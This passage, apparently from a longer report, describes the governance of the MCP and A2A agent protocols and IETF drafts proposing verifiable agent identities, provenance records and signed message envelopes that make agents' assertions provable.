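Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, and A2A joined it in the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. Shared governance may make it easier to agree on fields that work across both protocols, but it doesn't by itself add those fields.

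Some proposals have been submitted as drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, so a draft shows interest but not agreement. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) proposes verifiable identities for agents, a cryptographic record of which agent started which, and explicit authorisation for exchanges between organisations. *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026) proposes an A2A extension that puts each message in a signed envelope with an expiry date, a stated purpose and limits on how the recipient may use the data.

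A signed envelope would come close to the public commitment that Singh wanted in 1998. If the outside firm's agent signed "valid" and the certificate turned out to have expired, the company could prove what the firm had asserted and when.
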